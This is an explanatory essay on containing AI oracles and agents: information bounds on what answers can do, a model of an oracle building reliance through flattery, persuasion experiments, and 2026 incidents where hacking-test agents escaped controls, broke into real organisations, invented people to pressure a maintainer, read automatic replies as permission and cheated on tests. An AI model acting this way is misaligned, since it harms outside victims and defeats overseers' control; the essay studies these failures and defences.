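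*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can bring about any one of $N$ distinguishable states has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits. In a fixed environment with no randomness, $N$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The formula assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance, but an oracle can read people's replies before it answers again. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that allows for this and is never smaller than the first.

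One choice from 1,024 answers carries at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. A hundred such choices carry at most 1,000 bits, because there are $1{,}024^{100} = 2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible sequences. At five bits per letter, 1,000 bits can encode 200 letters, enough for a short set of instructions.

These numbers limit how finely an oracle can select outcomes. Compare it with a machine that picks answers at random, and suppose people respond to both in the same way. If the answers carry $k$ bits in total, the random machine has a 1 in $2^k$ chance of giving exactly the answers that the oracle would have given. It follows that

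$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{oracle}) \le 2^k \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{random answers}).$$

An oracle that picks one answer from a list of 1,024 can make an accident at most 1,024 times as likely as a random pick would, however capable the oracle is. If a random answer would cause an accident once in ten million questions, the oracle could raise that to about once in 10,000. Over a hundred successive answers, the factor grows to about $10^{301}$, and the bound is useless.

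As with the switch that could control a floodgate, the bound does not limit how bad an accident can be. Suppose the engineers at a chemical plant ask a question-answering system whether they can safely vent a tank near a town, and will act on its answer whatever it is. "Yes" carries one bit, and if it is false it could kill thousands of people. A coin flip would give the same answer half the time, so a hostile system can at most double the risk. Most of the danger comes from the engineers' decision to obey. A system that controls a million lamps in a sealed cellar has up to a million bits of empowerment but cannot hurt anyone.

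The engineers would not obey a coin, but they might obey an oracle that had answered 99 yes-or-no questions correctly in a row. A coin has only a 1 in $2^{99}$ chance of matching that record. The comparison between the oracle and a coin therefore has to include every answer that helped earn the engineers' trust, and the bound it gives is then far too weak to be useful.

### How reliance on an oracle can grow

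Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds this growing trust into a mathematical model. A person follows the oracle's advice in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message changes that fraction:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds reliance, for instance by flattering the reader, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. In this model, the reader is a part of the interface that the oracle can widen.

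In Oberman's example, an oracle earns approval from a person, who gives more approval as they come to rely on the oracle. A message that builds reliance earns 0.1 units less approval now because it is slightly less helpful. It raises $\varepsilon$ by 0.01 for someone who starts with no reliance, which earns an extra 0.01 units in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before, and reliance does not fade.

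Such a message at the start of a session brings in about 0.097 units over 15 rounds, which is too little to justify sending it, but about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is enough. If the conversation never ends, the oracle does best to send 64 such messages in a row and then stop, by which time the person follows its advice 47% of the time.

Checking what each message tells the person to do would not stop the oracle from building reliance, because a message can do so while recommending what the person was already about to do. Oberman finds that two restrictions imposed from outside the conversation work better. A cap on $\varepsilon$ limits how much control the person can lose from then on, whatever strategy the oracle uses. Keeping sessions short and resetting reliance to zero before each one removes the oracle's incentive to build it. In practice, though, wiping the software's memory may not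 reset the person's trust.

Neither the cap nor the reset undoes what the oracle has already led the person to do. Both also make the oracle less useful, since the cap limits good advice as well as bad and the reset throws away helpful context. The numbers in the example are invented, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

### What size and training add to persuasion

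Experiments have measured how far language models can change their readers' opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. They surveyed 25,982 Americans, some of whom first read a message. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten added about 2.9 points, so each further gain takes a much larger model than the last.

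Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models' advantage over smaller ones seemed to come from writing coherently and keeping to the assigned position. The leading models already did both every time, so the researchers expected that increasing size alone would make models little more persuasive.

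A conversation gives a model more to work with than a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The researchers then compared several ways of making the models more persuasive:

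- Ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.
- A second model, trained to predict which of several replies would persuade best, raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.
- An instruction to offer facts and evidence made the models 27% more persuasive than an instruction simply to be persuasive.
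- Tailoring the conversation to the individual reader added less than one point.

The most persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make up information lowered its accuracy further but did not make it more persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

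*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well leading AI models and skilled people persuade others. It is a preprint from June that has since been revised. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

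| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

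The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

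Much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

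The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, there was no longer a detectable effect on a new donation.

### A stronger effect or a new kind of effect

Human persuaders did everything the AI did in these experiments, but to a lesser degree. People already knew that a conversation can shift opinions or prompt a gift. The mechanism also looks familiar, since people too were more persuasive when they made more claims. The AI's speed gave it an advantage, much as faster switching let the lamp controller send more text in a minute. Nothing in the results resembles strong uncontainability, where people could not recognise how a plan works even if they saw it.

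But the experiments were unlikely to reveal a new kind of effect, because they measured gifts of up to £1 and agreement with policies, and the researchers told the models which strategy to use. Testing whether an oracle could talk its guards into releasing it would require guards with a real reason to refuse. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another played the supervisor, and the "oracle" won surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about trained staff. If their results hold, though, even escape by talking is within human ability.

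Persuasion that is stronger but of a familiar kind can still make the worst outcome in the effective action space worse. A safeguard that depends on one person fails if that person gives way once, so the chance of success over many attempts matters more than the average shift in opinion. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. At 2% per attempt, it would be 87%. In the first two of the four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. These percentages do not apply to people guarding a dangerous system, because releasing it is a much bigger step than changing a survey answer.

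Persuasiveness increases slowly with model size, so a sudden jump is less likely if developers only make models larger. This is weaker evidence about capability in general, because later training made a larger difference than size did and developers can keep improving that training.

### Which restrictions hold at any capability

Limiting the AI to human speed removed its lead over the coached debaters, but this might not work for a more capable system, which could choose better arguments in the same 50 words. The limit does guarantee a cap on bits per minute. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100 when the researchers slowed the AI down.

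Erasures and BoMAI's short episodes allow much richer answers, but they protect people only if the system actually pursues the reward its designers chose. Greater capability does not make a system more likely to do so.

Restricting an oracle to a fixed list of answers can guarantee protection against any oracle if people also decide in advance how they will use the answer. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds that it already knows are safe to handle. It asks the oracle which ones to test first and uses the answers for nothing else. A hostile oracle can waste the laboratory's time by choosing useless compounds. If a machine runs the tests and staff see only the finished results in alphabetical order, the oracle cannot use a hundred answers to spell out a message to them. The laboratory gives up any compound that is not on its list and any explanation of the oracle's choices. People must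 also work out beforehand what would happen if each answer were wrong.

A system that outputs free text still has a limit like the hacked Super Nintendo's. Whatever the text says, its direct effects cannot go beyond what its readers can do. For example, a reader without passwords or keys cannot hand them over, and one in a sealed room cannot pass anything on until the door opens. Asking a second person to approve each action helps less if both people have read the same text, since an argument that misleads one may well mislead the other.

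This bound loosens as soon as people use the answer. If an oracle describes a new drug, someone eventually has to make it and give it to patients, and the bound then includes whatever the drug can do to them. The makers can test it as strictly as they would a drug from a source they had no reason to trust. That would catch many harmful answers without anyone having to guess the oracle's intentions, but a two-year trial cannot detect harm that appears after ten years.

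## AI agents that reached outside systems during tests in 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to a computer that carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Unlike an oracle, it can therefore affect the world without a person reading its output and acting on it. AI companies test how well these agents can break into computer systems, often with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must enter a practice network and retrieve hidden data. During several such tests in 2026, agents broke into the systems of real organisations that were not part of the exercise.

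### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with controls in place to keep them off the internet (Fortune, 2026). The agents got past those controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards.

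Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune reported early on that they were looking there for answers to the benchmark. The research organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the scoring software worked. On either account, the attack served the task OpenAI had set.

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face intrusion on a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The barriers failed, and the models also pursued the task in ways their developers did not want. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The outside review provides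 less information about those weeks because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported in August.

### Claude models that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet.

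- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it, and Claude went on to enter the systems of a security company.
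- An unreleased research model broke into one company's online application after it failed to reach its fictional target.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 concluded in its written reasoning that the systems were real, but continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The research model stopped when it worked out its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

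Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right about the open connection but less convincing about Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, all involving the same testing partner and the same misconfiguration. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

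In a similar accident during one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model broke into a real website after testers mistakenly gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. Its agents had to get through three connected practice networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

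AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents stayed inside the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. But AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

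AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued a hard task persistently, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the permitted networks. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no one was watching the runs live. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also left the permitted networks in some runs where they had everything they needed.

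In the terms of the Loss of Control Playbook, these agents had access to the internet but not permission to attack anyone on it. The only safeguards against such attacks were the wording of the task and what the models had learned in training.

### Whether the opening or the skill mattered more

On the interface view, most of these incidents came from channels that the testers had left open. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the internet connection was there from the start, so every organisation that the agents reached was already reachable. Claude broke in using basic techniques that many human hackers could have used. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents. That check would not have required predicting what Claude might do.

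On the capability view, the open channels mattered only once models could find a use for them. AISI writes that testers commonly allowed internet access, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough. Newer models could do more with much the same access.

The lack of known incidents in earlier tests is weak evidence that those models stayed in bounds, though, because nobody had been looking closely. Anthropic's first incidents happened in April and came to light in July, and the two victims the company could reach had noticed nothing. AISI is still checking its older tests for similar behaviour.

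The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for the capability view. OpenAI had put up a barrier, but it had a fault that nobody knew about. The agents discovered that they could reach the outside world, an outcome that had not been modelled. A list of the test machines' intended connections would not have revealed this. OpenAI could still have acted on the earlier warnings, since repeated breakouts were a reason to distrust the barrier even before anyone found the fault.

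### What the 122 runs can show

AISI's tests come closer than the other incidents to holding the interface fixed while the model changes. AISI tested seven models, and all 122 runs allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the other five models took none.

These totals exaggerate the difference between the two models because one agent can add many actions to the count, so it is better to count runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If both models were equally likely to go out of bounds and the runs were independent, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs that did would be about 2%.

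The 78 runs were not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

The other five models had 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that went out of bounds as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 77% chance of staying in bounds for all nine runs. Even one with Mythos 5's rate would have a 12% chance. The five models' clean records therefore don't show that they were unable or disinclined to attack outsiders.

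### Separating ability from inclination

AISI later built a simulation to test for the behaviour it had seen in July. The models had permission to attack certain targets on a simulated internet, while others were out of scope. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in the simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the pre-release version of Astra in 29.2%.

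Because the simulation offered all three models the same targets, the difference must come mainly from the models. It could still be a difference in capability, in propensity or in both. If a model starts an unsanctioned attack in a fraction $p$ of runs and completes a fraction $q$ of the attacks it starts, the fraction of runs with a completed attack is

$$a = pq.$$

Astra's $a$ was about 4.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could have been 4.6 times as likely to start an attack and no better at finishing one, no more likely to start an attack but 4.6 times as likely to finish one it started, or a little over twice as likely to do each. AISI found that Astra engaged in more attack activity, which suggests that $p$ rose. But $p$ depends on capability as well as propensity, because a model cannot start an attack that it has not thought of.

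Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. Some of Astra's attacks may therefore reflect how it interpreted an ambiguous reply. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside targets.

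AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently if it detects that its environment is simulated. More capable models may be better at detecting this, so how much this distorts the results could also vary with capability.

OpenAI reports the opposite, that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its coding tool, Codex. Both findings could be correct, since one model might be more careful than another in ordinary programming but less careful when assigned to hack something. A developer therefore can't measure a model's propensity to exceed its scope once and apply that number everywhere.

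AISI has also measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests. It defines cheating as seeking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder reported rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates for OpenAI's models show no steady rise either.

### A break-in that the models were told to attempt

Telling every model to carry out the same attack largely removes the difference in propensity. AISI did this in a test it reported in December 2026. The models had to take control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had not planted a route into the network, and the models had no internet access.

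Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table lists these results with the earlier ones for OpenAI's models, and a dash means that no figure was reported.

| Model | Cheated in hacking tests | Completed an unsanctioned attack in simulation | Broke into Zero Energy when told to |
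|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The last column is the best evidence here that capability enlarges the effective action space when the interface stays the same. The routes into Zero Energy were presumably open to GPT-5.6 Sol as well, but it could not find them or could not follow them to the end. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the successful models used attack paths it "did not intentionally place", which is what the capability view predicts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar gap on another benchmark, where Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Neither model solved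 any of the benchmark's hardest challenges.

Larger budgets might change the comparison, since AISI expects them to improve results. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had no human defenders, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons.

AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, but a setup error initially gave the models more access than intended. If experts can misjudge the interface of a small network they built themselves, the owners of an ordinary company network probably misjudge theirs too. However, nobody has reported that these models reached anything outside the simulation. Switching off the internet is cruder than the defences Astra defeated, but it does not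 depend on anyone having found every route through those defences.

### A narrow task is not a narrow system

The agents in these incidents had narrow assignments, such as retrieving a flag from a fictional company, but one agent obtained a real company's data and another invented people to deceive a software maintainer. From the assignments alone, one would have expected at most some damage to a practice network. A narrow assignment therefore does not guarantee safety when the system has broad knowledge and an open channel to outside systems.

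The systems were general-purpose language models that had learned about email, software registries and how people respond to pressure long before they were given a flag to find. The incidents are much weaker evidence about systems trained only on one task, such as Go engines. A program trained only on simulated networks could not have invented a persuasive stranger, because its training would not have involved people.

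A program trained purely on practice networks might still do some of what these agents did. Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with basic methods, and a narrow program could learn such methods. If somebody left it connected to the internet, it might treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise, and it would have no way to recognize that it should stop. Anthropic's research model stopped because it recognized that its target was unrelated to the challenge, which took general knowledge that a narrow system would lack. Without that knowledge, the program couldn't carry out the more elaborate attacks, but it could also be less likely to stop during a simple one.
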